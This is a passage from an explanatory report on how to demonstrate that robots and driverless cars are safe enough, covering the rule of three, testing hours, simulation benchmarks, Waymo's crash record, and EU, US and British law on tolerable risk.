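The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 240 clean trials it gives an upper limit of 1.25%, or one dangerous failure in every 80 trials. The trials took about 6.6 hours in total, so a robot that failed dangerously once every 2.2 hours on average would still have had a one in 20 chance of a clean record.

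The rule works for hours as well as trials. Neither Figure AI nor BMW has said whether the 1,250 hours that Figure's robots spent at BMW passed without a dangerous event. If they did, they would rule out only rates above about one dangerous event in 400 hours. Digit's 65,000 hours, if also free of dangerous events, would rule out rates above one in about 22,000 hours, which is within performance level a, the lowest level.

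The factor of 3 depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars from the American research institute RAND, uses the same formula and notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. The factor is then about 0.7, so less than a quarter of the testing is enough. At 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6.

### Three million clean hours

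Performance level d, the usual grade for the safety functions of collaborative arms, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that by observation alone would take about three million hours of operation without such a failure. One robot working 16 hours a day would take more than 500 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 robots would take about half a year.

Any dangerous failure during the test makes it longer.

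| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed to show a rate below one in a million | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 188 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 296 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 394 days |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 485 days |

Robots that are safer than the limit requires can also fail this test. A robot with half the permitted rate of dangerous failures would have only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without one. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, a robot would have at least one dangerous failure in about a quarter of such tests. A manufacturer therefore needs either a robot that is much safer than the limit requires or enough time to continue testing after a failure.

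Collecting these hours among people would be reckless, because a robot that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours would do so about 300 times before the test ended. Running the robot in a workcell behind a barrier would keep those failures from injuring anyone, but it would provide poor evidence about failures that people trigger.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of later use. A thousand robots that work only from April to September are never tested in low winter sun, however many hours they run. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone notices every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody.

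### What an update or a new task does to the count

A software update changes the machine being tested, so strictly the count of hours goes back to zero. If a company updates its robots every month, 1,000 of them collect 480,000 hours on each version, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 160,000 hours. The company would need about 6,250 robots to reach three million hours before the next update.

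Developers can sometimes reasonably argue that test hours from before a small change still count. A programmer who corrects one line in a program like those in *ACE-CaP-0* can see what the line affects, though even there the paper calls for testing success again after changes. The argument is much weaker for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix. A safety function with its own circuits can keep its test record when the policy is updated, because the update doesn't change those circuits.

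A new task can weaken the evidence from earlier testing more than an update can. *Robotics Harness Optimization* compares scores on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with scores on a version that changes the tasks and the positions of objects. Two learned policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, scored over 90% on the standard version, but on the changed version OpenVLA scored 0% and π0.5 scored 12.83%. The comparison comes from a project promoting a rival method, which scored 45% on the changed version. A lower success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more danger, but if a policy fails nearly every time on a rearranged table, its earlier safety record probably no longer fully applies.

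An average over many tasks can mislead even when nothing changes. If a fleet runs for three million hours without a dangerous failure but spends 1% of that time handling knives, its 30,000 hours with knives rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000 hours. A restaurant whose robot chops vegetables all day could face a risk 100 times higher than the fleet's advertised limit.

### Testing the parts

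Engineers usually avoid the wait by testing components and calculating the rest. Kalra and Paddock point out that a car component is much simpler than a whole vehicle, and that a laboratory can recreate the conditions the component will face. For example, testers can inflate side airbags at a range of temperatures.

For the pair of speed-measuring circuits described earlier, confirming that each circuit fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure. With 100 circuits running on a bench, that takes 125 days. Engineers can then calculate the pair's much lower failure rate instead of confirming it directly, which would take 15 million hours.

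The weak point is the assumption that only 2% of failures have a shared cause. Tests of single circuits don't measure that share, and if it were 20%, the pair would fail ten times as often and drop from level d to level c. The method replaces a rate that is too small to observe with an assumption about independence. Engineers can support that assumption with experience of similar circuits, but they have little comparable experience with learned policies, and a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates.

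### Simulation aimed at the edge of failure

A simulator can also save time by skipping the uneventful hours. Suppose a child runs up behind a household robot once in 10,000 hours of work. To keep this hazard to at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, the robot may fail in at most one encounter in 100. By the rule of three, 300 clean simulated encounters would show that, and a computer could run them in an afternoon. This assumes that the testers have thought of the situation, know how often it occurs, and have a simulator in which the robot behaves as it would in reality.

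*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses a two-stage program to search for situations in which a robot has difficulty picking up an object and putting it down.

1. It runs 20,000 simulated attempts, half on each of two robot arms, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight, its friction, and the number of obstacles.
2. It finds the conditions in which one of the arms succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, and runs another 10,000 attempts there. Attempts that almost always succeed or almost always fail add little information about where the limit lies.

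The whole campaign took less than 14 hours on one workstation. For this arm, the line at which half of all attempts fail is roughly

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.) An operator could turn this into a rule about what the robot may lift.

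The second stage improved the predictions only slightly. Given one failed and one successful attempt, a model using the first stage alone rated the failed one as riskier 75.4% of the time. Adding the second stage raised this to 78.0%, though some of that gain may come from having twice as much data. The failures that matter most near people happen in conditions where the robot nearly always succeeds, far from a boundary at 50% success.

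To pass ROBOGATE, a policy needs at least 92% success, at most 3% drops and no collisions, and its speed and rate of missed grasps must stay close to those of a reference controller. The separate limit on collisions improves on a single success rate. But the test for learned policies has only 68 scenarios, and by the rule of three, 68 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 4.4%.

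Kim ran seven learned policies through those scenarios, and none completed any of them. One version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 missed the object all 68 times without hitting anything, while Hugging Face's SmolVLA collided with something in 66 of the 68. Their success rates were the same, but only SmolVLA would have been dangerous to stand beside.

The same version of GR00T had scored 97.65% on LIBERO tasks in another simulator. Kim concludes that a benchmark score doesn't predict whether a robot is ready for a factory, and promotes a separate validation step. But the objects, camera positions and lighting also differed, which may explain the gap. The connection between the policies and the simulator could also be at fault, since all seven policies failed even the easiest scenes. A scripted controller succeeded every time, but it probably didn't depend on the camera images, so its success may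 not rule out such a fault. Either way, the score from one simulator didn't hold in the other, and Kim has not yet carried out the planned comparison with a real robot.

*ACE-CaP-0* includes that comparison for one task. The AI model refined one charger program entirely in simulation, and the program failed all 30 trials on the real robot. The robot couldn't grasp the plug, apparently because the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spot at close range. When the model could use the simulator to answer particular questions and check the answers on the robot, the program succeeded in all 30 trials. Each approach had only one development run, so the size of the difference may be partly luck.

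### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a company can measure their rate sooner. In the earlier example, speed monitoring had to stop the arm with a 90% success rate about 120 times in a working year. A few weeks of logs would be enough to estimate the rate of these stops and to notice if an update doubled it.

Estimating serious injuries from near misses requires a stable ratio between the two, and that ratio can change when a machine replaces a person. The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars and for human drivers in the same cities. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes, of which roughly three, or one in 60, were serious. At the human ratio, about ten would have been serious.

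That error was on the cautious side. A similar error could understate the danger of a heavy humanoid, which might rarely bump anyone but cause a severe injury whenever it falls. Near misses also go uncounted more easily than injuries, as Gruendel alleged about Figure AI.

### Staged release and safety cases

Another approach is to release a few robots, watch them, and add more if nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind for self-driving cars. They also recommend that regulators schedule reviews of the requirements and tighten or relax them as evidence comes in.

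The rule of three shows how fast such a release can safely grow. After n hours without a dangerous failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/n per hour. If the next stage lasts ten times as many hours, it could have up to 30 dangerous failures, whatever n was. If it lasts only twice as many, it could have up to six. A company can avoid most of these failures by stopping the whole fleet after the first one, if someone recognises it and the robots can stop safely. The people beside the robots in each stage still face a risk that the previous stage was too short to detect.

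A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. Waymo describes it as a formal explanation of how a developer determined that its system is safe enough to release. The developer divides the risk into hazards, sets a limit for each, and gives evidence that the system meets it. For Digit 5, the main claim might be that the robot won't fall on anyone. The supporting claims, each with its own tests, would be that the robot detects people, starts to kneel early enough, and rarely topples while kneeling.

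Writing out the argument in a safety case lets an outside reviewer challenge a particular step instead of a general impression. It also shows how doubts about individual claims add up. If a case rests on 20 separate claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them hold is 36%. A safety case fails most easily when it leaves out a hazard, and its author usually wants to conclude that the robot is safe.

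### What RAND calculated for cars

Driverless cars are the only large precedent for autonomous machines operating among the public. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. For American drivers, the rates were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for injuries |
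|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. For the second row, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second. The third row allows for bad luck by requiring an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement.

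Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever other methods companies used.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, got its miles by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers, adjusting the human figures for the areas where its cars drive most.

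| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touched its moving car, whoever was at fault. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer causing injuries, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

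Waymo made these calculations itself, but it takes the crash data from reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data for others to check. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has also published an independent estimate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them than for human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

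### Objections to the comparison

The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on how many crashes the smaller group has had, and Waymo's 183 injury crashes are plenty to detect an 82% difference. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, objects that Waymo's miles are a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drive in a year. The objection is mistaken about the statistics but fair about coverage, because the record contains no appreciable snow and the comparison leaves out freeways.

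Other objections concern the human crash rates used for comparison. Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the first row of its table but not in the third, so the third row, if anything, understates its advantage. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are better than an alert, sober driver. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

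Some of Waymo's cars drive empty, which could lower its count of injury crashes because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much as crashes that caused an injury.

The weakness most relevant to robots is that Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so the total may not describe the version passengers ride in today. Waymo accepts this and doesn't use the total to approve new software. It relies on its safety case before each release and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

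That process can miss flaws. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A low average crash rate had not revealed the flaw, which every car with the same software shared. A fleet of identical robots would have the same problem.

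### Why deaths are hardest to measure

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate that RAND used, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Only a record of zero deaths would come close to showing an improvement with 95% confidence. Even if the cars reduced deaths by 80%, they would have only about a 55% chance of having none.

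With so few events, someone has to decide whether each one counts. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car struck a man in Dallas in August and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Under Waymo's rules, such a death would presumably count because the man touched its car, even though a human driver hit him first. Excluding cases like this would require judging fault, and Waymo has an interest in the outcome.

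Waymo has also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, the simulated car avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, the car avoided 82% of them. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, not any new kinds that a driverless car might cause.

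### Robots have no mile

Much of the data that made Waymo's comparison possible is missing for general-purpose robots. For cars, police have recorded human crashes for decades, governments estimate how far people drive, and federal rules require companies to report crashes. Even so, IIHS found the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Other driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Robot makers publish hours worked or boxes and totes moved, but seldom the number of dangerous failures, which is also needed to calculate a failure rate.

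The choice of unit can change the result. Robot A in the first example drops a load near people once in 100,000 lifts, or once in 2,000 hours. If it averages only five lifts an hour, because it works more slowly or spends most of the day waiting, the rate falls to once in 20,000 hours, although each lift is as dangerous as before. Rates per mile can also mislead. American drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing the first figure with a driverless fleet's count of crashed vehicles would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

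Benchmarks might eventually supply a common unit, but they measure success. Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, a profile of a start-up that tests robots independently, says there are "no well-run, standardized robotics benchmarks" today, a gap the start-up hopes to fill. *RoboDojo* (2026) is one attempt at such a benchmark, with tests in simulation and on real robots. Eight of its tasks give the robot instructions it hasn't met before, though the skills they require appear in its training data.

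Records of rare failures are even further behind. Koetsier cites an estimate by Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI training data, that humanoids are about ten years behind driverless cars in systems for collecting failures and learning from them. The number of robots is less of an obstacle. If the roughly 7,500 humanoids that started real-world work in the first half of 2026 each ran for 16 hours a day, they would log three million hours in 25 days. But they come from many makers and run different software, so their hours can't be pooled as evidence about any one of them.

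Giving each hazard its own unit may be more practical than looking for one that covers everything a robot does. Testers can count dropped loads per lift, missed people per encounter, and falls per hour on its feet. The injury formula given at the start can then combine these rates using the exposure at a particular workplace. Some of these tests are short. To show that Digit 5 topples in fewer than one in 10,000 kneels, Agility would need 30,000 kneels without a topple, which one robot could do in about 250 hours at two a minute. Testing whether a robot detects people takes longer, because the encounters have to include hard-to-see workers in realistic proportions. Some hazards depend on what the robot is holding, such as bleach or a hot pan, and testers can't count these failures until someone has thought of the hazard.

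## The law and the level of risk that counts as tolerable

Someone has to decide how rare a robot's dangerous failures must be, however long a company tests the robot. Most safety laws don't give a number. They state a general aim, standards committees set technical limits, and the maker or employer judges whether a particular robot is safe enough.

### The maker's duty in the European Union

The main European law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, the maker must:

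1. set the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that is reasonably foreseeable
2. identify the hazards
3. estimate each risk from its severity and probability
4. decide whether the risk needs reducing
5. eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk, first through the design, then with guards and other protective measures, and only then by warning and training people.

The regulation sets no number for step 4. It aims for "a high level of protection" and requires makers to minimise any risk they cannot eliminate. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the maker must come as close as possible. The maker then declares that the machine complies and puts the CE mark on it.

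Step 1 is hard for a general-purpose robot. The regulation defines a machine as parts joined "for a specific application", and it requires an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its "defined task and movement space". A maker could define the task narrowly, such as carrying totes in a mapped warehouse, but the robot would then lose much of what makes it general-purpose. If the maker defines the task broadly, as "housework", it has to assess hazards it can't list.

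Customers can also take on the maker's legal duties for a robot. A restaurant does so if it teaches its robot to carve meat, which the maker never planned for, and this creates a hazard that requires a new guard and a change to the safety controls. Someone who makes the same change to their own robot at home does not take on those duties.

Several of the detailed requirements apply directly to failures described earlier.

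| Requirement | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| No part of the machine, and nothing it holds, may fall or be ejected | Robot A's dropped loads |
| Losing power or a connection must not create a hazard | Digit, which falls without power |
| A normal stop must end with the motors' power cut off | A walking robot, which would have to kneel first |
| The machine must limit the need for people to intervene | Robot B's 5,000 stops a year |
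| The design should avoid monitoring that needs long concentration | A co-worker expected to catch rare failures |

The law's wording is often absolute. For example, errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". No manufacturer can guarantee that. In practice, engineers meet such requirements by using performance levels, which allow a small rate of dangerous failures.

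Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record the data behind their software's safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records could provide some of the failure data that Figure AI and Agility have not published. But they exist only to prove compliance when an authority asks, so workers and researchers may never see them.

### When a maker needs an outside assessor

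Manufacturers assess most kinds of machine themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do this work. Two of the six involve AI. They cover safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

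When a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. The notified body might examine the network that detects people, but not a learned policy that only moves the arms. This limit makes sense if the safety function is independent of the policy. It works less well for hazards such as bleach in the wrong bucket, which perhaps no separate safety function can recognise.

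The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Most neural networks learn during training and then stay fixed in use. Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, suggests that the regulation applies to systems based on their capabilities and not only on when they learn, so a fixed network could still need outside assessment. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, the maker of a robot with a fixed, built-in network for detecting people might be able to assess it without an outside body, although missing a person would be just as dangerous.

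The official guide to the Machinery Regulation may settle this, but it is not legally binding. The European Commission has published four draft chapters so far. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group writing the official guide had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions in October 2026, three months before the regulation applies.

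Humanoids are not on the list as a category, but the Commission can add them. It would have to consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how exposed they would be and how likely they would be to avoid it. Outside assessment becomes compulsory for a category with a serious inherent risk if, for instance, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Walking robots that work near people seem to meet both conditions.

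The Commission must also look at past accidents, but humanoids have almost no track record. The data are poor even for older machines. The European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), mention inconsistent national data and limited detail in a study of accidents with high-risk machinery.

### How standards fill in the numbers

A maker that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Makers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance in another way. Standards committees, whose members include manufacturers' employees, therefore make much of the decision about tolerable risk.

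These references are changing just as the new law takes effect. In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, to the list under the old directive. It also repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. No list under the new regulation appears to have been published yet. In April the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 standards for the changeover, and planned to restrict some that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. ISO 10218 could therefore still help the maker of a robot arm with its force limits, but not with a neural network that detects people.

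Without harmonised standards, makers still have to assess the risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that can fall, is not finished, so makers of these robots have to work out more of the safety argument themselves.

Governments can also object to a standard. France told the expert group that the draft revision of ISO 12100 conflicts with the regulation's requirement for physical guards, because the draft allows alternatives where guards are not practical. Others replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The regulation requires guards for transmission parts such as gears and belts, but generally allows sensors and other protective devices for the moving parts that carry out the machine's task. The regulation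 mentions people and machines sharing a space, so it does not rule out robots without barriers.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some AI that serves as a safety component in a product. A robot maker would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU changed the law so that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, makers can gain a presumption of conformity by following standards written for the AI Act.

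In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment, which it says will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani argue that the change leaves protection for workers uncertain. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

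The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products also start on 2 August 2028, so the delay is not specific to machinery. The Machinery Regulation's recording requirement might help with the forklift, but only if an authority asked for the data. Ståhl and Romani's point about the content of the future rules is stronger, because standards cannot guarantee protections that the law leaves out. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, likewise says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

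### The United States

OSHA has no standard specific to robots, so it applies general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power. Where no rule fits, it can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To use the clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards, such as the American version of ISO 10218, can serve as evidence of both.

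These duties fall on the employer, not on the company that designed the robot. After Regina Allen Elsea's death in Alabama, for example, OSHA cited the car parts plant where she worked. A robot maker is more likely to face a lawsuit, as Litton did after Robert Williams's death. Lawsuits are a poor way to set a limit on risk because they come after an injury, concern one accident at a time, and often end in settlements, which set no precedent.

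The European and American systems are similar in practice, because a European maker can often approve its own robot, just as an American employer can decide that a robot is safe enough to use. But the European maker must write down its risk assessment before the sale, so an authority can check it before anyone is hurt.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives numbers for tolerable risk in its 2001 guidance, which measures risk as the chance that a particular person will die in a given year.

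| Yearly risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in unusual circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The figures are guidance. The upper limit is rarely the deciding factor because most British industries are far below it. Even in construction, only about one worker in 50,000 dies in an accident each year. The legal duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer would therefore still break the law by using a robot with a risk of 1 in 10,000 if a cheap sensor could halve that risk.

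### From a machine's failure rate to a person's risk

HSE's limits apply to a person, while a performance level applies to a safety function. To get from one to the other, extend the injury formula given at the start with the chance of dying if hit:

yearly risk of death = failures per hour × hours per year × chance of being present × chance of not avoiding harm × chance of dying if hit

Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year and fails dangerously once in a million hours. A worker is within reach in a quarter of these failures, cannot get away in half of those cases, and dies one time in ten when hit. These three probabilities are invented.

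10⁻⁶ × 2,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

The worker's risk of death from this robot is 1 in 40,000 a year, which is 25 times the broadly acceptable level and one-fortieth of the limit for workers. The next table applies the same probabilities to robots that fail dangerously as often as the weakest safety function at each performance level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Yearly risk of death |
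|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 400 |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 4,000 |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 13,000 |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 40,000 |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 400,000 |

Only level a exceeds the limit for workers, and even level e does not guarantee a broadly acceptable risk. The risk depends as much on the three probabilities as on the failure rate. If the level d robot were a heavy humanoid, someone were always beneath it with no chance of escape, and half of all falls were fatal, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, which is the limit for workers.

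HSE's limit covers all the risks of a person's job, so the risks from ten such robots around one worker have to be added together. With the original probabilities, the worker's risk of death is 1 in 4,000 a year before counting any other danger at work. The figures also leave out injuries that people survive, which in the original example are nine times as common as deaths, or about 1 in 4,400 a year for each robot.

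With the original probabilities, keeping the risk below the limit for workers of 1 in 1,000 requires less than one dangerous failure per 25,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 75,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Digit's 65,000 hours would almost be enough if they included no dangerous failures, although it worked behind barriers. Showing that the risk is below the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million would take 75 million such hours, or about 13 years for 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day. A company could therefore show by observation that its robot is below the limit for workers, but it would need other evidence to show that the risk is broadly acceptable.

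Between the two limits, the employer has to consider what further safety would cost. Suppose a better safety controller would make the level d robot's dangerous failures ten times rarer. Over ten years, it would prevent an expected 0.000225 deaths per exposed worker. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, close to the value British officials use, the benefit is £450. No law defines "grossly disproportionate", but if it means ten times the benefit, the employer would have to pay up to £4,500. With four equally exposed workers, the figure would be £18,000. Counting nonfatal injuries would raise it further.

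### Should a robot only have to be safer than manual work?

None of these limits depends on how dangerous the job was before the robot arrived. Some people would instead allow a robot once it causes less harm than the manual work it replaces.

The best argument for this view is that manual work already injures many people. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warehouses have recently recorded about five injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, roughly twice the average for private industry. In construction, about one worker in 10,000 dies each year. If robots could halve those rates, delaying their use until they met a stricter limit would allow injuries they could have prevented. Employers also impose the risk of a back injury on warehouse workers who lift boxes all day, just as they would impose the risk of being hit by a robot.

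Others hold that a risk imposed by a machine must meet a stricter limit. Their best argument is that the employer saves labour costs and the maker earns money from the robot, while the people who still work beside it bear the danger. Those workers cannot control the robot and may be unable to predict what it will do, whereas someone lifting a box can at least slow down or ask for help. HSE applies similar reasoning when it sets a limit ten times stricter for members of the public, who bear a risk for the benefit of others.

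A hypothetical building site shows how both sides can be right about the same robot. Ten people work there, each facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Robots then replace five of them and add a 1 in 40,000 risk for each person who stays.

| | Before the robots | After |
|---|---|---|
| People on site | 10 | 5 |
| Yearly risk of death for each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.000625 |

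Expected deaths on the site fall by 37.5%, so the robots pass the comparison, but each remaining worker's risk of death rises by 25%. The five who left no longer face the site's dangers, though they may have lost their income or moved to another dangerous job.

The conflict disappears if the robots also make the job safer for the workers who stay. If they took over the work at height and removed more than a quarter of each remaining worker's original risk, everyone on site would be safer than before. Requiring that nobody's risk goes up seems a better test than comparing totals, because it keeps the benefit of replacing dangerous work without exposing a few people to more risk. The test would still need an upper limit on risk, or a robot could qualify merely because the old job was very dangerous.

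Comparing the number of injuries with and without a robot can also mislead, because injuries differ in severity. Many warehouse injuries are strains. A robot that prevented three strains a year and caused one crushed hand would reduce the number of injuries by two, but few people would call the warehouse safer. A lifting aid or a slower pace might also prevent those strains without putting anyone near a robot, so the robot should have to be safer than the best practicable way of doing the job by hand.

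The Machinery Regulation does not let a maker excuse an avoidable hazard by showing that manual work is worse. Employers face a harder choice, because British and EU rules also require them to avoid hazardous manual lifting where they can. A warehouse manager who rejects a robot because it might drop a box on someone still has to address the risk of back injuries from lifting.
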